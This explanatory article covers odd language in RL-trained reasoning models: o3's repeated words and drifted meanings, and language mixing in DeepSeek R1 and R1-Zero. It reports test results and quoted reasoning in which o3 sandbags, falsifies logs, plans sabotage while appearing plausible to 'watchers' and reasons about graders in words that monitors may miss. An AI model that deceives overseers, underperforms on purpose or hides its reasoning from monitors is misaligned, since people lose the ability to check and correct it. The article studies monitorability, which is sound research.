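# Unusual words, clipped phrasing and mixed languages in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

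## How does reinforcement learning change the way a model writes its reasoning?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. Models have become very good at mathematics and programming this way. Some have also started to repeat words that don't fit the sentence, drop articles and verbs, or switch from English to Chinese and back in their reasoning.

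Odd language in a model's reasoning matters in practice because the reasoning is one of the few places where people can see what the model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend automated monitors that read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they list a drift away from legible English among the developments that could undermine this monitoring. Odd language may also show how far later training has moved these models from the human text they first learned to write from.

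### Learning to predict human text

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Even a short sentence provides several predictions to train on. In an example from *Simulators* (janus, 2022), "The answer is a question", the model is given "The" and has to predict "answer", then is given "The answer" and has to predict "is", and so on.

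This stage produces a base model, the model as it exists before any further training. Its probabilities approximate the human-text distribution, which is how likely people are to write any given stretch of text. Predicting text well takes more than matching its style. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. A model can't reliably continue that document unless it has learned long multiplication. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

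The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes for itself before its final answer, and it serves as working memory. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers at each token. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can get from the late layers back to the early ones only through the tokens the model writes, so the model has to write something down during a long enough series of steps. To multiply 347 by 28, for example, a model might write 6,940 (347 × 20) and 2,776 (347 × 8), then read both back and add them to get 9,716.

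Nothing in the architecture makes the reasoning a model writes as its working memory readable, and the tokens could in principle carry meanings that no outsider can decode. Korbak and colleagues attribute the present readability of most reasoning to a "natural language prior", meaning that the base model has learned to use words roughly as people do and keeps doing so when it starts using them to calculate.

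### One sum, two ways of training

Two methods of further training affect this habit very differently. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) applied both to the same small base models, using school arithmetic problems. In one problem, John takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives new customers 30% off, and the model has to work out how much John pays.

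Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts. An example might contain a question, worked reasoning and an answer, such as "the discount is 100 × 0.3 = $30, so the cost is 100 − 30 = $70." Much as in the base model's training, the penalty at each token of the worked solution is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. If the model puts most of its probability on "dog" where the example has "discount", it is penalized at that word even if it would still have reached $70.

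Outcome-based reinforcement learning, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards a correct final result and does not score the reasoning. The model has no worked example to imitate. It produces several rollouts, which are complete attempts with reasoning and an answer. If the correct answer is 70, for example, a program checks whether the last number in each rollout is 70.

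*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a widely used recipe that samples 16 rollouts for each question. It rates each rollout by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 rollouts end in $70 and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then gets a rating of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct rollouts more probable and the wrong ones less so. The rating applies to the whole rollout, so a clumsy or mistaken sentence in a correct rollout receives the same +1.73 as the line that calculates the discount.

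| Part of the text | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Question | No score | No score |
| Chain of thought | Token-by-token comparison with the example | No score of its own; shares the rating that the answer earns |
| Final answer | Token-by-token comparison with the example | Right or wrong |

In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B correctly solved a problem about the discounted price of dog grooming. The fine-tuned version wrote two short lines, one for the discount and one for the price. The version trained by reinforcement learning began "The total cost of the dog is $100", repeated that price, took 30% off it, and concluded that the grooming costs $70. The problem gave no price for the dog. The phrase seems to have come to mean the groomer's charge, and the reward did not penalize it because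 the answer was right. The trace was chosen for illustration, and the model solves only about a quarter of such problems after training, so this is decent evidence of what the reward allows but not of what causes drift in large models.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not scoring the reasoning itself. Human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from finding better ones, and over a long training run the model could learn to game a second neural network that graded its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore skipped supervised fine-tuning for the experimental model R1-Zero and rewarded it only for answering correctly and for putting its reasoning between two markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

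### Measuring the distance from the starting point

Researchers generally quantify how far training has moved a model using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, suppose only "grooming" and "dog" can follow "The total cost of the". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained model gives each 0.5. The natural logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the base model's is −0.59 for "grooming" and 1.61 for "dog". The KL divergence is the average of these two values, weighted by the trained model's probabilities, which is 0.51.

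The divergence would be 0 if training had left the probabilities unchanged, and 1.76 if it had reversed them, so that "dog" had 0.9. The result also depends on which model's usage is averaged over. Averaging over the base model's usage, and inverting the ratio to match, gives 0.37 for the first case instead of 0.51. The divergence can grow without limit when one distribution gives almost no probability to a word that the other uses regularly.

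Many training recipes keep the model near its starting point, called the reference model, by subtracting from the reward a small multiple of the KL divergence between the two. This penalty applies to any change, whether or not it hurts readability. It can also be quite weak. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek used a multiplier of 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore kept R1-Zero near its recent versions, but a series of small changes could still take it far from the base model.

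### Three kinds of strange text

Language drift occurs when a model's writing moves away from the distribution of human text during training. People use this term, or call the reasoning "weird", to describe at least three phenomena that may well have separate causes.

A verbal habit is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than people do. The best-known cases come from o3. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage in which o3 wrote "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

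Telegraphic phrasing is clipped text that leaves out verbs, articles or spaces, as in hurried notes. Another o3 passage in the same essay has "we can sabotage in more direct way", which omits the "a" before "more" without changing the meaning.

Language mixing is switching between human languages within one chain of thought, as R1-Zero did. For example, a model working out the groomer's bill might write "so the 折扣 is $30", using the Chinese word for "discount" in an English sentence.

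People sometimes leave out articles in their private notes. Bilingual speakers often switch languages mid-sentence, which is why Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing is always real drift. A model that writes in these ways might only have moved from one kind of human writing to another, such as from textbook prose to rough notes. It is much harder to imagine a person writing the "illusions" passage.

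Semantic drift, in which a familiar word takes on a new meaning, is harder to spot than any of these. The "cost of the dog" seems to be a small example. Legibility, which is how well a reader (human or model) can follow a chain of thought, is a separate matter. Someone who reads Chinese and English can easily follow the mixed sentence, but the sentence about the dog is misleading even though its English is flawless.

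### The simulator picture

The theoretical interest of these changes goes back to *Simulators*, an essay about base models that predates reasoning models. *Simulators* proposed that a model trained purely to predict text is best thought of as a simulator, which continues a text as the text's human sources would. If the text opens with a forum quarrel, the model continues the quarrel. It can also continue a speech in which a character is planning something, without having any stake in the plan. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move under those laws.

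Training teaches a base model to predict the next token in existing documents. The model writes no rollouts during this training, and no reward depends on the outcome of a longer text. As its predictions improve, its own continuations become harder to distinguish from the documents it learned from.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes both conditions, since the model now writes whole texts and the reward depends on how they end. The essay drew this contrast, so its central claim was never about models like o3. People dispute how much of its account still applies to these models. Marks and colleagues argue that much of it does. In their view, the base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users talk to.

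Marks and colleagues' account predicts legible reasoning only if a model treats its chain of thought as the Assistant's thinking. The Assistant is a human-like character, so it should think in human-like language. The model might instead treat the chain of thought as a mechanism for producing the Assistant's behaviour, and Marks and colleagues do not know which is the case. They expect much more post-training (everything that follows the base-model stage) to make models less like their base models, which would weaken the account, but they noticed no such weakening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

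A simulator's reasoning should be a plausible continuation of something a person might have written, but some of o3's reasoning doesn't appear to be. The timing of the strange text also points to reinforcement learning, since models start out reasoning in the language of their original training and, according to 1a3orn, sometimes turn strange only after a long period of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Earlier assistants were trained almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, whereas outcome-based training relies heavily on checking answers and may no longer favour legible writing at all.

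Human writing on the internet includes shorthand, chat logs, bad translations and corrupted files, so a line that looks strange beside a textbook may still resemble other human writing. This makes the claim that no person would write such text the weak step in the argument. The objection is somewhat convincing for clipped or mixed-language reasoning, but much less so for "illusions illusions marinade".

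Reinforcement learning may also weaken the simulator in some contexts but not in others. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that indicates a conversation. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued with the file data of a programming notebook, as if the request were text inside one. A base model might do the same.

Another of their tests had the opposite result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails), and had the model continue the user's message. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model leaned towards whichever side led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically stayed near even odds. Later training had therefore shifted the model's predictions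 even when it was writing the user's words.

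## Which words did o3 overuse, and when did they appear?

The "illusions marinade" passage is an extreme case. Much of o3's odd vocabulary appears in sentences a reader can more or less follow, and a few of the words seem to have gained new meanings. Outsiders know these sentences mainly from tests for scheming, which give a model a reason to deceive its overseers. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for deception, published many of the sentences with colleagues in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) then looked at versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in its training.

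### Odd words in readable sentences

The instructions for one test in the 2026 study prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. A version of o3 saved before its safety training considered running code anyway but decided not to, partly because "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "Vantage" seems to mean something like "record" here. A little earlier, the model had called running code "parted of conversation", where a person would write "part of the conversation".

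Other words add no meaning that a reader can work out. In another test, the same version was deciding what to tell a safety review board when it wrote "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". The sentence reads better without "makes illusions".

A longer example comes from a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model wrote that its testers couldn't tell a cunning model from an incompetent one, since both would score low. It then wrote an objection: "But overshadow parted illusions: The typical model (ChatGPT) is high performance". One of the study's authors posted this passage in the online discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Overshadow parted illusions" appears where a person might write "there's a catch", and the surrounding argument is coherent.

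The meaning of "Myself", capitalized mid-sentence, is less clear. The model wrote "Myself (analysis channel) is internal", apparently referring to the part of its output that contains its private reasoning. A few sentences later it wrote "Myself as ChatGPT", which seems to mean the assistant that users talk to. Schoen believes that o3 often distinguishes between the two. Other readers interpret "Myself" as an ordinary "I" or "we" in most of the published cases. Too few passages have been published to settle the question.

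The released o3 also got stuck in loops. 1a3orn quotes a passage in which the model had deliberately answered questions wrongly and was reasoning about whether to admit it. It wrote "they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" and repeated those verbs more than ten times. Then it wrote "Ok I'm going insane", proposed to step back, and returned to the question.

### Counting words against web text

Schoen and colleagues counted the strange words in 2025, because a handful of passages can't show how common they are. According to OpenAI's note to the 2026 study, the researchers compared each word's frequency in the chain of thought with its frequency in general web text, using a word list from 2017, and looked for extreme outliers.

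The ratio for each word is its share of the words in the reasoning divided by its share of the words on the web. If "marinade" made up one in every million words on the web, a ratio of 8,344 would mean about eight uses in every thousand words of reasoning.

That ratio is o3's actual ratio on a set of science questions, according to 1a3orn. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the ratio for "marinade" was 6,943. According to later discussion of the same counts, "overshadow" appeared on science questions at up to about 60,000 times its frequency in web text.

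Only rare words can have ratios this large. "The" makes up about 5% of English text, so a model that wrote nothing else would reach a ratio of only 20. The method is good at finding rare words that a model uses unusually often, but a ratio alone doesn't give the proportion of the reasoning that is odd. Subject matter also affects the ratio. Reasoning about chemistry contains far more "enolate" than the web does because of its topic, not because of a verbal habit. Subject matter doesn't explain "marinade", since neither a physics problem nor a test of honesty requires the word.

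Loops distort the counts too. One commenter searched the reasoning from a sandbagging test and found 114 uses of "marinade", 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A word could therefore have a high ratio because o3 uses it throughout its reasoning or because o3 got stuck repeating it in a few transcripts, and the published ratios don't distinguish between these cases.

The counts are more useful for a comparison between kinds of task. People sometimes suspect that a model uses strange words to hide its reasoning from the people reading it. If so, the words should be more common in alignment tests, where the model has something to hide, than in science questions. "Marinade" was about 20% more common in the science questions. 1a3orn concludes that the word is probably not there for concealment, unless the model has learned to use it everywhere so that its presence gives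 nothing away. That exception seems far-fetched to me-

 a word spread that evenly would conceal nothing in particular, and nobody has pointed to anything in o3's training that would reward it.

### Words that changed their meaning

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o3's ability at tasks such as programming before giving it any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from part of this capability training. They were studying what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model when the task does not mention grading or monitoring.

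They concentrated on five tests. In one, the model is asked to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to a safety board that can deny it upgrades. Another checks whether the model falsely reports success on an impossible programming task. The other three involve falsifying a treatment plant's logs, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and deliberately underperforming on a science quiz.

The study tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across successive checkpoints and recorded whether each use referred to something outside the scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, "scoreboard" could mean the players' running tally or an unseen system outside the game that scores the model. Early checkpoints rarely used these words. Later checkpoints used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever was grading or overseeing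 the model.

Some of this increase came from more frequent reasoning about graders, rather than from changed meanings. On the alignment tests, the share of samples that mentioned possibly being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the capability training. "Reward" can refer to the training reward more often without changing its meaning. "Aggregator" is better evidence of semantic drift, because English speakers don't usually use it to mean a grader.

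Longer reasoning does not explain the change either. In the log-falsification test, reasoning about oversight rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model's incentives did matter. Its awareness of being evaluated rose during training in the default sandbagging test, where the model is told that a high score will block its deployment. The researchers found no such rise when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

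Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read large amounts of reasoning by hand to find the new meanings, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to find from frequency counts. A word like "scoreboard" is common enough on the web that its meaning can change a lot without producing an extreme ratio. The new meanings also make monitoring harder, because someone who searches the reasoning for "grader" will miss a sentence about the "aggregator", even though the sentence is otherwise plain English.

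"Watchers" is the mildest case. 1a3orn quotes o3 planning to sabotage a task while trying to "appear plausible to watchers", who might run tests. 1a3orn suggests that this could be an early step toward an unintelligible language, as more words take on private senses and those senses drift further apart. One skeptical commenter on the essay pointed out that religion and fiction are full of unseen watchers who police people's thoughts, and another that anyone who had to write their thoughts down would consider who might read them. Their objections are reasonable, since most English speakers would understand "watchers" immediately.

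"Redwood" has moved further from its usual meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5, it noted that the model sometimes wrongly named Redwood as the source of the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this was necessarily a mistake, because the model they studied uses "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Across the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In the test where the word was most common, it appeared about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens.

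The word even appears beside names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly when the model is recalling similar tasks that may never have existed. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist similarly reads it as a general term for all alignment researchers and possibly some unrelated ideas. People also broaden names this way, as when they call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. A reader who doesn't know that the word has a broader meaning here will draw a false conclusion about what the model believes, with nothing in the sentence to warn them.

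nostalgebraist also has an objection to the study's central concept. Imagine two people who write almost identical tasks. Alice thinks only about the task, while Bob expects the model to consider how he will mark it. The same thought about marking is then outside Alice's scenario and inside Bob's, and the model can't tell which of them wrote the prompt. nostalgebraist adds that the study doesn't seem to share the instructions used to detect metagaming.

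Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition but said many cases are clear, such as a model that decides not to cheat because a monitor might notice, when the task mentions no monitor. The objection is a good reason to be cautious about the study's percentages, but it weakens the finding about words less. Whether "aggregator" means a grader is a separate question from whether the grader belongs to the scenario, and a count of how often the word appears doesn't depend on either.

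### Before and after safety training

The repeated strings seem to have a different origin. Schoen at first attributed them to capability training, as did most people who had seen them. After gaining access to the earlier checkpoints, Schoen reported with surprise that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before safety training, and attributed the worst cases in the released o3 to that stage.

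"Vantage", "parted", "illusions", "overshadow" and "Myself" all occur in the passages from before safety training, as do the new uses of "watchers" and "Redwood". Capability training therefore seems to have produced the vocabulary and the shifts in meaning, while something later made the model much more likely to repeat the words in long runs.

OpenAI's system card for o3, which reports the model's safety testing, describes a method called deliberative alignment that teaches the model to reason about OpenAI's safety policies when a request might be unsafe. In the supervised fine-tuning part of this method, a copy of the model receives the relevant policies and writes reasoning that applies them. The model in training then learns to imitate this reasoning without seeing the policies. This stage directly trains the words of the chain of thought, unlike outcome-based capability training.

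It is odd that such a stage would make the reasoning less readable. The model might have picked up loops by imitating reasoning that another copy wrote, but this is a guess, and nobody has published the fine-tuning examples needed to test it. The comparison is also between a checkpoint from part of the capability training and the finished product, so anything OpenAI did in between could be responsible. Schoen accepts that the result doesn't show that fine-tuning necessarily makes reasoning less legible. A cleaner experiment would apply only the safety stage to the late checkpoint and count the repeated strings before and after.

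The 2026 study does give before-and-after figures for reasoning about graders and oversight, and they moved in different directions:

| Test | Late capability checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging on a science quiz | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misaligned actions also fell in the log-falsification test, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, but rose in the sandbagging test, from 1.7% to 10.8%. Since o3's reasoning did not change in one direction between the two versions, the repeated strings may also have become more common in some settings than in others. Schoen gave no figures for these strings, overall or by test.

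Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the fall in the log-falsification test means that the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. The changes in vocabulary also make it possible that the model kept writing about graders in terms that the automated monitor didn't recognize. This is plausible because it took a lot of manual reading to find "aggregator", but the monitor would have to have missed many cases to explain a fall from 54.9% to 2.7%.

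### Few transcripts, and mostly from tests

Almost nobody outside OpenAI can check these findings directly. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of o3's reasoning, and most of the published passages have gaps where the researchers cut text. In the worst loops, they replaced the repetitions with a note that the words repeat "10+ times". Outsiders can't tell from these passages how long a typical loop is or what fraction of transcripts cont ​ain one.

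The researchers may also have picked the strangest passages. One sceptic guessed that the public was seeing roughly the oddest one in a thousand, but withdrew the guess when shown the frequency counts, which cover far more text than the quoted samples. Schoen adds that the 2025 study almost always printed randomly chosen examples beside the selected ones. Selection therefore can't explain why "marinade" is so common. It could still mislead readers about how the word is typically used, which the ratios don't measure.

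The evidence is thinner for everyday tasks, such as fixing the bugs in a program. When a reader of the 2026 study asked to see reasoning from such tasks, a co-author replied that the model was often just as preoccupied with what the grader might check, but the co-author had few transcripts to support this. There were exceptions, such as a set of about 100 tasks in which the user explicitly permits an action that would otherwise be worrying. Only one of those tasks produced extensive reasoning about grading. The five tests used for the word counts are not a representative sample either, because the researchers initially chose them for technical convenience.

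Even a complete transcript can be hard to interpret. In one published example, the late checkpoint is given a benchmark question and must say whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model speculates at length about who wrote the question and which dataset it came from, then gives the wrong answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya present this as a case where the reasoning does not show why the model answered as it did. nostalgebraist also found the transcript hard to follow, but thought the model was making a fairly sensible attempt to work through a badly worded question, partly by trying to remember the paper it came from.

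## Why did DeepSeek-R1-Zero mix languages, and does mixing help?

R1-Zero is easier to study than o3 because DeepSeek released the model and described its training in detail. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on web pages and e-books. Neither the reward nor the short English template around each question favoured any language for the reasoning.

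*DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the mixing came from the base model, whose training text was mostly Chinese and English. The questions in the reinforcement learning data were also all in Chinese or English. This explains which languages R1-Zero mixed, but not why a model that could reason in either one would switch halfway through a problem.

Switching languages may have persisted because the reward did not penalize it. It may also have spread because it helped rollouts reach the right answer more often. Preventing a model from switching should make it less accurate only if switching helps.

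### Readable examples and a language reward

DeepSeek wanted users to be able to follow the reasoning of R1, its main public model, so it began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. To create them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt each problem several times and kept the attempts with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. To remove mixed languages, DeepSeek told the chat model DeepSeek-V3 to translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

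The examples also changed the voice of the reasoning. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek warns that it largely designed this lively first-person style, and that the style could lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Readable examples did not stop models from mixing languages during the reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek therefore introduced a language consistency reward, which is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this number directly to the reward for the answer.

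A correct answer to a maths problem earns a reward of 1, so a correct rollout with a few foreign words still scores higher than a wrong one entirely in English (1.9 versus 1.0 in this example). The language reward matters most when all 16 rollouts are correct, as can happen on an easy problem, because little else then separates them. Suppose 15 of them are entirely in English and the other scores 0.9 for language. The group's standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives each English rollout a rating of +0.26 and the mixed one −3.87, a heavy penalty for a few foreign words.

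The reward checks only which language the words belong to. It would give o3's "illusions illusions marinade" full marks.

### What readability cost

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This model is far smaller than R1 and had learned from the same readable examples. Without the reward, its language consistency got steadily worse during training. With the reward, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek plots the scores as curves but doesn't state the size of the coding loss.

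This result doesn't show that suppressing language mixing made R1 itself less accurate, though later studies cite it as evidence of that. The drop in accuracy may not come from the lack of mixing. Without the language reward, a problem that all 16 rollouts solve teaches the model almost nothing, since every rating is 0. With the reward, the same problem trains the model on language alone, which could slightly disturb its other skills whether or not mixing is useful.

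DeepSeek also published scores for each stage of R1's training. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests:

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 |
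| R1 Dev3 | About 800,000 further examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Second round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 |

The drop in scores from R1-Zero to Dev1 may not be due to Dev1's more readable output, because Dev1 had learned only from a small set of examples and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the size of that set. The finished R1 matches or beats R1-Zero on AIME and is much better at programming, but it scores lower on CNMO. Too much changed between the two models for these scores to isolate the effect of using one language.

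Neither remedy removed mixing completely. DeepSeek filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the 800,000 examples and used the language reward again in the second round of reinforcement learning. When *Nature* published the research, a press summary from Nature Asia (2025) still listed occasional language mixing among R1's limitations.

### R1 switched more often than R1-Zero

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, counted switches between Chinese and English in responses to MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Their program ignored formulas, variable names and function names such as "sin", so an equation in a Chinese sentence did not count as a switch. They compared DeepSeek's models with the Qwen family, which includes the QwQ reasoning models. These are the results for problems in Chinese:

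| Model | Type | Responses with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat model | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning model | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Reasoning model | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
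| R1 | Reasoning model | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

R1 switched languages in 27.1% of its responses and R1-Zero in 10.9%, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 to stay in one language. Neither model switched on English problems.

The other columns make the comparison less clear. Mixed responses from R1 contained about 16 switches on average, and those from R1-Zero about two, yet R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in another language. R1-Zero may have switched rarely but for longer, while R1 may have inserted single English words into Chinese sentences. R1-Zero may also have answered about four of the 500 problems entirely in English, which would account for the 0.82% without adding any switches.

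Li and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero rarely mixed languages in their tests because they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If a model gives an English word a 1% chance at each of 200 points in a Chinese response, sampling tokens according to their probabilities would produce at least one switch 87% of the time, while greedy decoding would never produce one. DeepSeek used sampling during R1-Zero's training, so it may well have seen more mixing.

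Greedy decoding can't be the full explanation, because Li and colleagues also used it for R1. DeepSeek found that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more, so repetition may have inflated R1's count of language switches. Li and colleagues also accessed the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, and the quality of such hosts is part of a separate dispute about R1's legibility.

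Li and colleagues conclude that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the stage that triggers mixing, though they acknowledge that they had no strictly controlled comparison between stages. The Qwen results fit this conclusion well, but the DeepSeek results do not. R1-Zero is the only reasoning model in the table known to have gone straight from a base model to reinforcement learning, and it mixed languages only slightly more often than the chat model V3. Its base model switched languages in 32.2% of responses, but they disregard that figure because the base model often rambled about irrelevant things.

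They also followed one small model, Tina-Open-RS1, through its training. Other researchers made it by further training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 with reinforcement learning. On English maths problems, the share of mixed responses rose from 25% at the start to 73% at step 800 and 100% at step 1,800. Mixed responses also scored better at first, averaging 0.44 against 0.28 for responses in one language. Reinforcement learning favours responses that score higher, so an advantage like this would make mixing more common.

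By step 1,200 the advantage had reversed, with mixed responses scoring 0.56 and the others 0.61. The published percentages are all multiples of one sixty-fourth, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint and only nine unmixed ones at step 1,200. With so few responses, both the early lead and its reversal could be partly due to chance. The scores also seem to pool different problems, so mixed responses could score higher if the model mixed languages more often on easy ones. Although this is decent evidence that mixing can increase during reinforcement learning, it only weakly supports the idea that mixing increases because it helps.

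### Blocking the switches

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing helps by blocking every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview, the model that mixed most, worked on Chinese problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 91% by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking tokens might itself do damage, because it forces the model to use words it would not have chosen. However, blocking English raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The model also did better on these questions when they were in Chinese (87.7%) than in English (84.3%). On MATH500, it did slightly better when the questions were in English.

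These results suggest that the model gains from using whichever language it handles better for the task, which doesn't imply that switching between languages is useful in itself. For example, a person who reads physics mainly in English may think better about physics in English without gaining anything from switching.

Li and colleagues also tested individual switches. At nearly 12,000 points in MATH500 responses, they compared a continuation that switched language with one that did not. The model made some of the switches itself, and the researchers forced others where both languages were fairly likely. About 80% of all the switches made no difference to whether the final answer was correct, 10.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9.2% did the reverse.

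The helpful and harmful language switches nearly cancel out. Changing any word early in a long calculation can alter everything after it, so some answers would change even if language had no effect. Replacing words with synonyms from the same language would show how many answers change for this reason.

Whether a switch would help was partly predictable, though. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict this from the model's internal activity, then used its predictions to force or block switches. The best timing they found improved accuracy only slightly. Over five random splits of the problems, the average gain was 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. On AIME 2024 the gain was at most 3.3 points, which is one problem out of 30.

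### Questions in other languages

Chinese and English are the two languages these models know best, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of reasoning language for a question asked in Hindi. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages using school and university questions and logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

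They identified the language of each line of reasoning and measured mixing by the entropy of those languages. Entropy is 0 when all the lines are in one language and rises as the lines are split more evenly among several languages. This measure largely misses a single English word in a Chinese line, which Li and colleagues would count as mixing. It is also 0 when the question is in Arabic and all the reasoning is in English.

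Mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and it increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, the average entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level. The final answers were usually in the language of the question.

Another experiment restricted models to reasoning in certain scripts. Reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115% in relative terms, depending on the model. Accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles was also higher when models reasoned in Latin or Chinese script, and lowest when they reasoned in the puzzle's own script. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, models did about as well in the puzzle's own script as with no restriction.

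Allowing Latin and Chinese script together was no better than allowing only one of them. This is the most direct evidence on whether combining languages helps, and it suggests that the gain comes from using a language the model is strong in. But the result comes from logic puzzles, and it doesn't rule out that an English term occasionally helps in a Chinese proof.

Reinforcement learning on the model itself can't explain some of this mixing. DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by supervised fine-tuning of existing models on the 800,000 examples, from which it had removed mixed-language reasoning. Even so, in all three pairs that Wang and colleagues compared, the fine-tuned model mixed languages more than the model it came from. In the 70-billion-parameter version, for example, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models learned to rely on English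 and Chinese, even for questions in other languages, because the examples were mostly in those two.

They also applied the logit lens to the models, a method that converts the activity of an intermediate layer into the token it would predict. When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, its intermediate layers mostly predicted tokens in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written reasoning.

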